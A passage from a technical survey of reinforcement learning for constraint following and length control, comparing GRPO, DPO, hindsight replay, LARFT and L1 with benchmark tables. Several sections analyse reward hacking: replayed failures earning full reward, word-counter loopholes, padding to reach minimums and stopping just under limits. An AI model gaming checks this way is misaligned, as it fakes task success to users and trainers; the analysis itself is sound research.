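For two responses with scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first ranks higher is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). With more responses, POLPO trains the model to increase the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. It scored about four points higher than GRPO with either reward on Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts. But ordinary DPO on the same comparisons scored 61.0, so almost all of this gain came from the comparisons rather than the more elaborate ranking model. Like the other methods, POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no response clearly beats another.

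### Prompts that teach nothing

When every response in a group earns the same reward, as with the chess prompt, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for the policy. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Such groups are common. Suppose a policy meets each of five constraints 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It meets all five in only 7.8 percent of its responses, so under the all-or-nothing reward, 72 percent of groups of four contain no success. With 16 responses per prompt, the number that Pyatkin and colleagues use, the share falls to 27 percent, but training requires generating four times as many responses. Such groups are also common late in training, when most responses pass. If a policy passes 95 percent of the time, 81 percent of its groups of four contain only passes. The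 fraction reward helps with hard prompts, because responses that fail in different ways usually earn different amounts, but it doesn't help when all the responses miss the same constraint.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group:

δ = 2 √C · (r − 0.5),

where C is the number of constraints and r the fraction met. For the party prompt, δ is +1.73 for a response that meets everything and −1.73 for one that meets nothing. In most of their experiments, it makes up 20 percent of the final advantage. A group of complete failures now pushes the policy away from what it wrote. But a group in which every response meets two of the three constraints gets δ = +0.58 throughout, so the update reinforces responses that all break the prompt.

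On the researchers' own test with groups of eight responses, Gemma 2 2B met all constraints on 29.0 percent of prompts after ordinary GRPO and 32.6 percent with the second advantage. Llama 3.2 3B barely changed, from 24.8 to 24.9 percent, although it gained four points on IFEval. The researchers also sampled responses at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, so that each group included both more and less predictable responses. With groups of four, this added 2.0 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama on the researchers' test.

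Zhang and colleagues instead change the prompt to suit the response. Their method, hindsight instruction replay, works as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses, and each earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The program selects two of the failed responses.
3. For each, it deletes from the prompt the constraints that the response broke.
4. The response earns 1 under the shortened prompt, and training uses both versions.

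Response B, for example, is reused with a prompt that has the word limit and the keyword but no ban on commas. The same text now fails one prompt and satisfies the other, and the prompts differ only in the comma rule. This gives the policy more specific information about what went wrong than a reward of zero alone does.

The program chooses which failed responses to replay by scoring each one on the policy's uncertainty while writing it plus the fraction of constraints it met. The weight on the fraction grows by 5 percent per training step, so early replays favor variety and later ones favor near misses. The table compares this method with the fraction reward and with a version that replays failures at random.

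| Model | Test | Before | Fraction reward | Random replay | Selected replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 71.2 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFBench | 23.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench | 26.2 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | IFBench | 29.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

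On IFBench, replay itself and the selection of failures each account for about half of the gain over the fraction reward. The advantage is smaller on IFEval for Qwen3 4B, which started with a high score and had fewer failures to learn from. The method also worsens the familiar problem of rewarding bad answers. A response that meets only the keyword constraint is replayed with a prompt that has no other constraints, so it earns the full reward however badly it answers the request.

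Developers can also remove useless prompts before training. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, had Qwen2.5-32B write eight responses to each candidate prompt and kept the prompt only if between one and four of them passed. If a prompt was too easy, a language model added constraints, and if it was too hard, the model rewrote it from scratch. After five rounds on 21,000 prompts, 7,324 were in the right range, and 10,772 still had no passing response. Guo and colleagues dropped those 10,772, along with mathematics, code and reasoning tasks that their checks could not assess, which left 3,625 prompts for training.

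That set is small for this literature, but training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.64 to 83.73. The gain did not come from the checkers alone, because the reward also used a language model to assess the judged requirements and whether the response served the user's intent. When Guo and colleagues left out the filter for hard prompts, the score was 79.11.

In theory, an impossible prompt only wastes training time. That waste could account for the entire 4.6-point loss if the policy saw fewer useful prompts in the same number of steps. False passes may also contribute, since they do the most damage on prompts whose constraints few responses actually meet.

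Guo and colleagues also found that the number of constraints is a poor substitute for measured difficulty. Many prompts with one or two constraints were hard, and many with five or more were fairly easy. The right difficulty also depends on the model being trained. A prompt that the 32-billion-parameter model passes once in eight attempts may be too hard for the 7-billion-parameter model that trains on it.

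### DPO or GRPO

Developers can also use checkers to build pairs of responses for DPO, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts, with up to five constraints each. For the DPO pairs, they collected responses from five other models. The chosen response met every constraint, and the rejected response broke at least one. The models met all constraints in only 6 to 26 percent of cases, and the researchers ended up with 31,751 usable prompts.

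| Training on checkable constraints | IFEval (strict) | IFBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the Tülu 3 SFT model | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| DPO, starting from the Tülu 3 DPO model | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| GRPO, starting from the Tülu 3 SFT model | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| GRPO, starting from the Tülu 3 DPO model | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scores higher from both starting points, and by a wide margin on IFEval. On IFBench, its lead from the better starting point is only 1.3 points, or four prompts out of 300. These results therefore show an advantage on constraints that the policy practiced, but don't settle whether it extends to new ones. The final GRPO model, which began from the same DPO model, reached 44.6 on IFBench. Something other than the algorithm, perhaps the mix of prompts or the length of training, must account for the 14-point difference between the two GRPO results.

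The comparison also changes the training data along with the algorithm. GRPO learned from the policy's own latest responses, while DPO learned from a fixed set written by other models. Guo and colleagues removed part of this difference by having the policy write the responses for DPO, 64 per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.53 on IFEval, slightly below its starting score of 72.64. Eight rounds of DPO, with new responses in each round, left the score at 72.64, and fine-tuning on the passing responses alone gave 72.09. Guo and colleagues attribute these results to a shortage of usable examples, since only about a fifth of the prompts yielded a pair for DPO. However, they had selected the prompts to be difficult for a much larger model, which made them a hard test for these methods.

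Yamashita and colleagues' results suggest that DPO's formula isn't the handicap, and that it matters more whether the responses come from the current policy. In their setup, the policy keeps supplying new responses as it improves. Their DPO run, which compared responses by the checks they passed, scored 61.0 on Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts, while GRPO scored 56.4 or 57.1 depending on the reward. A policy that learns from old responses, or from those of other models, gets no feedback on its current mistakes.

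### The starting model

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the starting model. A base model has only learned to predict text, without SFT or DPO, while an instruct model has also been trained to answer requests.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (built on Llama 3.1) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
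| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The base models have no scores from before training because they lack the chat format that the tests require. After training, the instruct model scores higher on IFEval in all three families, while the base model scores higher on IFBench, by eight to ten points for Llama and Qwen.

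The base models were trained with a prompt format that told them to reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens for it, while the instruct models used their ordinary chat formats. Because of this difference, the comparison doesn't show that SFT and DPO make a model worse at handling new constraints. A model that reasons first can draft an answer, count its words and correct it, which should help with the counting and copying tasks in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the base models' better results. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of SFT and DPO would require training the instruct models with the same reasoning format and token limit.

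Among models that have already learned to answer requests, those with more training before reinforcement learning seem to do better. In the comparison of algorithms, GRPO reached 89.65 on IFEval when it started from the DPO model and 85.77 when it started from the SFT model. The Tülu 3 team found something similar in mathematics, where their SFT and DPO models reached the same reward on GSM8K's training problems, but the SFT model drifted further from its original behavior.

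### Gains on IFEval and effects on other skills

In their main result, Pyatkin and colleagues raised the Tülu 3 DPO model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Scores on length constraints improved most, from 68.6 to 89.3 percent, and scores on keyword constraints rose from 79.3 to 95.4 percent. For IFBench, the paper's introduction gives a final score of 45.9, but its tables give 44.6. The figures here come from the tables, which also differ slightly from each other on the starting score (25.2 or 25.5).

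Tülu 3's own reinforcement learning had raised the same DPO model's IFEval score only from 81.1 to 82.4, and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 82.6 to 83.2. Some of the team's smaller runs reached 84.8, but the team wanted a good all-round model, and these runs tended to do worse on other tests. Pyatkin and colleagues aimed only to improve constraint following, and used several times as many constraint prompts, with several constraints in each.

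The next table shows how this affected scores on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| The same model after IF-RLVR | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B as released (mathematics and constraints) | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base after IF-RLVR | 15.3 | 59.4 | 26.0 |

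The changes on GSM8K and BBH are small enough to be noise. The drop of 2.3 points on MMLU is probably real, since the test has thousands of questions, but it's small compared with the gain of eleven points on IFEval. The loss was larger on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of chat responses. The released Tülu 3 model, whose training mixed constraints with mathematics problems, gained on GSM8K and lost only half a point on MMLU, which suggests that a mixed training set can preserve other skills.

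The last row shows the limits of starting from a base model. The Qwen model that scored 53.7 on IFBench solved only 15.3 percent of the grade-school word problems in this test. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of SFT and DPO, and training on checkable constraints evidently doesn't make up for it.

Guo and colleagues report that their training preserved general skills, based on an average over 12 benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 56.44 to 57.57, but individual scores changed a lot. BBH fell from 67.94 to 58.74 and GSM8K from 83.70 to 79.30, while GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 22.22 to 31.82. Some of this may be chance, since the GPQA subset is small, but the nine-point drop on BBH is hard to dismiss. The scores of their Qwen2.5 models changed much less.

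Hindsight replay had smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues tested their three models on MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The two largest changes were on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.2 3B gained 2.8 points and Qwen3 4B lost 2.4.

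## Setting a reward for length limits

A word counter measures how far a response is from meeting a length limit, so a developer can base the reward on that distance as well as on whether the response passed. The right reward depends on who sets the limit and what it covers. A user may set an ordinary checkable constraint by asking for an answer of at most 200 words. A user may also limit the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, as in "think for 1,000 tokens". Developers often penalize long outputs during training as well, usually to save computation, even though no prompt mentions length. Such a penalty shifts the model's usual output length but can't teach it to follow a stated limit, because the training prompts don't contain one.

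### Why models miss word counts

Users measure length in words, but a language model writes in tokens. Many common words are a single token and rarer ones take several, so even a perfect token count would not give the number of words. To write exactly 200 words, the policy has to keep a running word count, wrap up the text as the count approaches 200, and stop there. It can't go back and delete a sentence unless it has written a draft first.

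Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, measured how well 26 models manage this. They took 360 tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering questions, summarizing and writing stories. They combined each with ten lengths, from 16 words to 8,192, and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 prompts. For exact targets, the score of a response is

100 · e^(5d) if it is too short, and 100 · e^(−2d) if it is too long,

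where d is the response's length minus the target, divided by the target. A response that is 10 percent too short scores 61, and one that is 10 percent too long scores 82. Shortfalls cost more because a user can delete surplus text. The table shows the average scores of five of the models.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
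| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only three of the 26 models reached 60 on exact targets. Most models did reasonably well on short texts and much worse on long ones. The high scores for "at most" limits probably overstate how well models control length, since an answer of ordinary length already satisfies a limit of 2,048 words. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems.

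Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the models' inability to track how many words they have written. They think reasoning models do somewhat better because they can adjust the length in intermediate steps. But reasoning did not help every model. It raised the exact-target score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55.4 to 61.3 but barely changed that of Qwen3-32B (57.6 without and 57.8 with), and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the ordinary one (44.0 against 48.4).

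### Pass or fail, or a graded score

Much the same team later built a training method around a graded reward. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, count the words in a response and compute

R = max( 0, 1 − |L − c| / c ),

where L is the number of words and c is the target. The reward is 1 at the target and falls in a straight line on both sides. It reaches 0 for an empty response and for one that is twice as long as the target, and it stays at 0 for anything longer. There is no tolerance band, so even a single missing word costs a little.

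The table compares this reward with four pass-or-fail checkers for a number of 200 words.

| Response | Deviation | LARFT reward | Exactly 200 | Within 10% | At most 200 | At least 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 words | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 240 words | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 words | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If these three responses form a GRPO group and the checker accepts only responses of exactly 200 words, all three get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Hardly any response hits an exact word count by chance, so most groups would get all zeros. Under the graded reward, the advantages are +0.88, +0.52 and −1.40, so the update makes the 240-word response more likely even though it misses the target.

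A pass-or-fail reward is less of a problem for maximum and minimum lengths, because many responses pass from the start of training. Pyatkin and colleagues used only pass-or-fail rewards, and their policy's score on IFEval's length constraints still rose by about 20 points.

The graded reward can also give a higher score to a response that exceeds a strict limit than to one that meets it. If a web form accepts at most 200 words, a response of 201 words is useless and one of 190 is fine. LARFT's formula gives the 201-word response 0.995 and the 190-word response 0.95. This formula suits a user who wants about 200 words, but a strict maximum needs a reward that drops once the response exceeds the limit.

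Partial credit has had mixed results in programming. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, compares a pass-or-fail reward for code with one based on the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit sped up training and wasted only a third as much data, but the final model scored 2 percent lower on a coding benchmark. The report suggests that partial credit may encourage incorrect solutions. This is probably less of a problem for length, because a text that is ten words too long needs only a small edit, while a program that passes half its tests may rest on a mistaken idea.

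### Training on exact word counts

To build LARFT's training set, Zhang and colleagues started from 1.51 million existing prompts and responses. They removed tasks for which a length target makes little sense, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and poetry, leaving 8,732 examples. A language model then rewrote each prompt to ask for exactly as many words as the existing response had, from 10 to 4,000. As with VerInstruct, the existing response shows that the request and the constraint can be met together. Because every target was an exact word count, the policy was not trained on "at most" or "at least" limits.

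LARFT adds a counting exercise to the graded reward. After the policy writes a response, it receives the text back with a question about how many words the text contains, and supervised learning trains it to give the true count. Every response can be used for this exercise, however far it missed its length target. The exercise has a small weight that shrinks to zero during training.

The next table compares LARFT with GRPO trained on the graded reward alone. The LIFEBench scores in the first column aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because Zhang and colleagues left out targets above 4,000 words. The second column gives the average error on short texts, and the third gives the quality of long texts as rated by an LLM judge.

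| Model and training | LIFEBench score | Error (words) | Quality | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 53.84 | 24.01 | 78.55 | 80.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graded reward | 70.94 | 9.01 | 75.72 | 79.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LARFT | 80.57 | 7.00 | 82.09 | 81.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 43.93 | 12.74 | 62.90 | 85.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded reward | 67.39 | 6.57 | 58.88 | 73.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LARFT | 77.52 | 6.98 | 62.41 | 81.35 |

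The reward alone accounts for most of the improvement on LIFEBench, with gains of 17 and 23 points, and the counting exercise adds about ten more for each model. No run used a pass-or-fail reward, so the results don't show how much the grading itself contributed.

The reward doesn't measure whether the text answers the request, so a 200-word text on any subject would earn full marks. Somewhat surprisingly, quality held up well. With the graded reward alone, it fell by 2.8 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama. With LARFT, it rose by 3.5 for Qwen and fell by 0.5 for Llama. The rise is weak evidence of better writing, because the judge's criteria included breadth and depth, and a model that used to stop too early can gain on both just by reaching the requested length. The KL penalty probably also helped maintain quality.

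The side effects on Llama 3.1 8B were larger. Its IFEval score fell by 12.5 points with the graded reward and 4.5 with LARFT. Its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by about eight points with both methods. The paper's text gives 2.02 points as LARFT's largest drop on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, which contradicts the paper's table. LARFT lowered scores by an average of 1.45 points across all four models and four general benchmarks.

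Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples made length control worse. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 53.84 to 30.05 on LIFEBench, although every example response had exactly the requested length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model needs to see failures as well as successes to learn where the boundary lies. Another likely reason is that fine-tuning trains each token separately, while the length of a 500-word text depends mostly on where the model places the end token, which is one of several hundred.

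Learning to count does not by itself give a model control over length either. Models trained only on the counting exercise changed by less than a point on LIFEBench (the smaller Qwen model went from 46.0 to 46.8, for instance). Reinforcement learning that started from these models scored an average of 3.93 points higher than reinforcement learning without the exercise, but 2.95 points lower than LARFT. These two gaps should add up to LARFT's full lead over the graded reward, but they total 6.88 points and the lead in the main results is 9.5, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

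The team also fitted a linear model to predict a response's final length from the network's internal activations at the first token. The prediction worked best for LARFT and became possible from about the tenth of Qwen's 28 layers. They interpret this as planning. However, the prompts in this test contained target lengths, so the linear model may partly have picked up the number in the prompt. If so, a policy that follows its targets more closely would appear to plan better.

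LARFT's word counter also has loopholes. It counts each unbroken run of English letters, digits, apostrophes and hyphens as a word, so the dash in front of a list item counts as a word, "naïve" counts as two because the accented letter splits it, and a chain of hyphenated words counts as one. A policy could use any of these to correct its count without changing the text's meaning, though the paper doesn't report any doing so.

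### Budgets for reasoning

A budget for reasoning is easier to meet in two ways. The limit is in tokens, the unit in which the model writes, and the task usually has a correct answer that a program can check, so the reward covers more than length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for N tokens" to mathematics problems, with N anywhere from 100 to 4,000, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used the same reward for a model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks:

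r_total = r_task − α · | l_target − l |.

Here r_task is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, l is the length of the output in tokens, and α is 0.0003 in both projects. Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct solution that misses the target by up to 3,333 tokens still gets a higher reward than a wrong one of exactly the target length.

Aggarwal and Welleck call the model trained with this reward L1-Exact. They then trained it further with a reward for maximum budgets, which produced L1-Max:

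r = r_task · clip( α · (l_target − l) + 0.5, 0, 1 ).

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. The next table gives both rewards for a budget of 2,000 tokens.

| Response | Exact budget | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

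The exact reward encourages a policy to continue for another 1,000 tokens after it has solved the problem. The maximum reward encourages it to finish early, and a correct solution that uses the whole budget gets only half the highest possible score. The maximum reward also doesn't drop sharply at the limit. A correct solution slightly over budget scores slightly less than 0.5, which is still more than any wrong solution scores.

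L1-Exact's average length came within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics problems, and within 20 to 40 percent on law, science and general-knowledge questions it was not trained on. The largest errors came from high budgets on tasks such as MMLU, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. These figures can understate the errors in individual responses because Aggarwal and Welleck average the lengths before comparing them with the target, so a response that is 500 tokens too long cancels one that is 500 too short. LIFEBench uses its exponential score partly to avoid this problem.

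Length control reduced accuracy only slightly. L1-Exact solved about 1 percent fewer problems than a model that had the same training without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model. Both did much better than S1, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, they led S1 by 20 to 25 percentage points, in part because S1 often cuts the model off in the middle of an argument.

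The method worked less well in the larger project. Jaghouar and colleagues simplified the task by using only a few fixed budgets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the method worked in trial runs with small models. In the main runs, the model got better at the tasks, but the length penalty shrank slowly and the model did not learn to keep to its budget. They don't know why, but training may have been too short, or α too small for a model that was already improving on the tasks.

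The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a third version, used for a commercial Korean model. Its developers set five fixed budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and trained with the exact reward for about 300 steps, then with the maximum reward for about 100. This order makes sense because the exact reward teaches the model to connect its length to the number in the prompt, and the maximum reward then removes the incentive to use up the budget.

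### Penalties that the prompt doesn't mention

Some length penalties are the same for every prompt. *Magistral* applies no penalty until a response passes a threshold length. The penalty then grows linearly, reaching 0.1 at the maximum length, where generation stops. If the threshold is 32,000 tokens and the maximum is 36,000, a correct solution of 34,000 tokens loses 0.05 from a reward of about 1. A long correct solution still earns far more than a short wrong one, so the penalty only discourages responses close to the cutoff.

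Mistral's developers raised the threshold from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000 so that the reasoning could keep growing, because longer reasoning solved more problems. The original version of GRPO averages its updates over the tokens of each response separately. Each token in a long failed response is therefore penalized less than in a short one, which can favor length even without a length reward. *Magistral* and LARFT both divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

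Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do want shorter outputs, but only as an average over all prompts. They choose a budget B and subtract a cost from the reward for solving the task:

r − λ · max( 0, (L − B) / B ).

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token response gets a penalty of 0.5 times the current value of λ. After each batch, the program raises λ if the average response was over budget and lowers it otherwise. If the outputs stay short enough, λ falls to zero and training continues without a penalty. Because λ depends on the average length, the model can use more tokens on difficult problems as long as it uses fewer on easy ones.

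When applied to L1's starting model, the method reduced the average output on four mathematics benchmarks from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 percent. The average still exceeds the budget of 2,000, possibly because responses could run to about 32,000 tokens in the tests but only to about 4,000 in training. The model used 3,976 tokens on competition problems from AIME and 1,556 on MATH. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the method can sacrifice. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 tokens, that limit is half of the total reward, so the benchmark results are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

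GRPO without any length penalty also shortened the outputs, to 3,484 tokens. That run had the same maximum of about 4,000 tokens during training, and a response that reaches it before giving its solution receives no reward. A cutoff can therefore act as an unintended length penalty.

### Padding, cutting and stopping near the limit

Suppose the manager asks for at least 300 words about the canceled party, although 50 would be enough. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a response must reach 300 words to earn anything, and repeating the same paragraph works as well as adding information. The formula rewards padding, but the evidence that policies learn to pad is indirect. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses with repetitive loops during LARFT's training, which suggests that such responses occurred, but they don't say how often.

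*LACONIC* reports that the untrained model used 3,019 tokens on MATH and 8,140 on AIME, while L1-Exact used 3,734 and 4,138, so the length of its answers hardly depended on difficulty. On MATH, L1-Exact wrote more than the untrained model and solved fewer problems (82.6 percent against 85.9). Some of the extra text was probably padding to reach a target, but Liu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

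Cutting content to save length is better documented, at least for penalties that the prompt doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues tried removing the max function from their penalty, so that a response below the budget earned a bonus for every token under it. Early in training, the outputs collapsed to extremely short, useless text and the reward dropped sharply. The run later recovered, but it ended with longer outputs and lower accuracy than the version with the max function. LARFT's reward avoids this problem by penalizing a response that is too short as much as one that is too long.

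A pass-or-fail maximum doesn't reward extra brevity in itself, but it favors a safety margin if the policy can't control its length precisely. Suppose its answer lengths are normally distributed around the target length with a standard deviation of ten words. Under a 200-word limit, its answers will be too long about 31 percent of the time if the target is 195 words, but only about 2 percent of the time if the target is 180. A reward based only on the checker therefore favors a target of 180 words over 195, and 100 over both. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The policy might also learn to write shorter answers when the user set no limit, but that too is an inference rather than an experimental result.

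A policy gains reward by stopping just inside a limit only if another part of the reward favors length. In reasoning tasks, the accuracy reward often does. *Magistral* reports that average output length grew along with the reward until it reached the length penalty and the cutoff, and LACONIC's training kept the average close to the budget. Both results are averages over many problems, so they don't show whether single responses end a few tokens below a limit. For ordinary answers, a developer would create the same pressure by combining a word limit with a reward model that scores longer responses higher. Under a 200-word limit, the highest-reward response would then be as close to 200 words as the policy could safely get, even if the request needed fewer.

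## Testing on constraints that were not trained

A policy that has learned to stay within 200 words may still fail at a task it never practiced, depending largely on how much the task differs from the training prompts. Suppose those prompts contained the template "at most {N} words", with limits from 100 to 300. A limit of 40 words is a new value in a known template. "At most three sentences" is a new template in a known category, length, and "write everything in capital letters" belongs to a new category. The setting can also change, for instance if a user writes in German or asks the model to shorten an earlier answer. "Keep it friendly" differs even more from the training prompts, because it is a judged requirement and no checker rewarded anything like it. The benefit of IF-RLVR tends to shrink as tasks differ more from the training prompts, and two of the three studies below found more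 losses than gains on judged requirements.

### New values and new wording

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 DPO model on the same constraint templates with three different ranges of values and tracked its IFEval score. In one run, every training value lay outside the test's range. For "at most {N} sentences", for example, N ran from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This policy consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range. A policy trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better.

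Practice with one set of numbers therefore doesn't fully carry over to another. Many answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so training on sentence limits between 20 and 40 gives the policy little practice at writing briefly. The lower score may reflect this lack of practice as much as a failure to generalize. A wider range avoids the problem because it includes tight limits.

Finished models have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues, who varied IFEval's word limits in steps of ten, also tested models on "cousin prompts", which slightly change a prompt's phrasing, context or task but keep the user's intent much the same. Their metric, reliable@k, measures whether a model performs consistently across these variants. They conclude that near-perfect accuracy on IFEval does not guarantee reliable service to users, who phrase their requests in many ways.

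### New templates, and how new they are

To test the effect of variety, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, as expected when a policy is trained on the test's own templates. The IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval templates were added. They still conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps a policy generalize. The experiment supports this only modestly, because even the smallest set had 34 templates. A run with five or ten templates in total would have been a stricter test of whether variety matters.

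The next table breaks down the IFBench results for the Tülu model and for the Qwen2.5 base model, which reasons before it answers.

| IFBench category | Tülu 3 8B DPO before (%) | Tülu 3 8B DPO after (%) | Qwen2.5 7B base after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |
| Whole benchmark | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |

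The Tülu model's score on word constraints, such as using only words of prime length, rose by 41 points from almost nothing. Its score on counting rose by only eight points, although teaching models to count was one of the aims of IFTrain. The sentence category has three templates, so its scores are based on few prompts. Qwen's overall benchmark score is far below each of its four category scores. The breakdown omits ratio constraints, copying and the hand-written tasks, and Qwen probably did much worse on those. Prompts with two constraints may also have lowered the overall score.

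The template lists from Pyatkin and colleagues show that some IFBench constraints closely resemble constraints in IFTrain, although the paper describes IFBench's constraints as unseen and out-of-domain.

| Training template (IFTrain) | Test template (IFBench) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
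| Use no word twice | Use no word more than N times |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords one, two, three and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Neighboring words must not start with consecutive letters of the alphabet | Neighboring words must not start with the same letter |

The keyword-position template is the same in IFTrain and IFBench except for the name of a variable. About five of IFBench's 13 word templates have a similarly close counterpart in IFTrain, which may account for part of the 41-point gain. Others have none, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, or writing two statements for every question. IFBench thus mixes constraints close to the training data with constraints far from it, and its total score doesn't separate them. Scores for individual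 templates would show much better how far the skill generalizes.

In *LIFT*, a study from AI21 Labs, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) class IFBench as in-distribution for a model trained on IFTrain. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain with GRPO for 180 steps. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, while its IFEval score rose only from 71.2 to 76.4. The larger gain on IFBench is consistent with the overlap between its constraints and IFTrain's, though IFBench also left more room for improvement.

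### Leaving out a category

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether training transfers to new categories by removing one group of IFEval constraints (letter case, format, length or keywords) at a time from the training data. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing letter case or format constraints hardly changed it, and the policy still reached 89.65 percent.

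The starting model already scored 82.9 percent on letter case and 94.2 percent on format, more than on keywords or length, so the results don't establish that a policy can pick up letter case and format from practice in other categories. Format in particular left little room for practice to help. How much leaving out a category changes the total score also depends on how many test prompts fall into that category. The experiment suggests that length and keywords need practice of their own, which is plausible because keeping track of 200 words is a different skill from producing a valid JSON file.

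### More constraints per prompt than in the test

Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on IFEval and IFBench when they trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt than with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. They therefore suggest training on combinations of constraints. The added constraints may force the policy to plan for several demands at once. A simpler explanation is that policies trained with more constraints per prompt practiced each template more often, since a prompt with six constraints gives feedback on six skills instead of one.

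In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the constraints in each prompt. Scores on IFEval and on CFBench, a test with many judged requirements, improved when the model was trained on a quarter of the constraints, then declined slightly as the share grew.

The two results may differ because the teams used different rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the constraints that a response meets, so an extra constraint gives the model another chance to earn reward. Zeng and colleagues use the all-or-nothing reward, so an extra constraint makes success rarer. Neither team varied both the reward and the number of constraints, so this explanation is untested.

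### Several turns and other languages

Pyatkin and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5 7B instruct on single-turn prompts, on multi-turn tasks in which the model rewrites an existing answer, and on a mix of the two. They tested each version in both settings.

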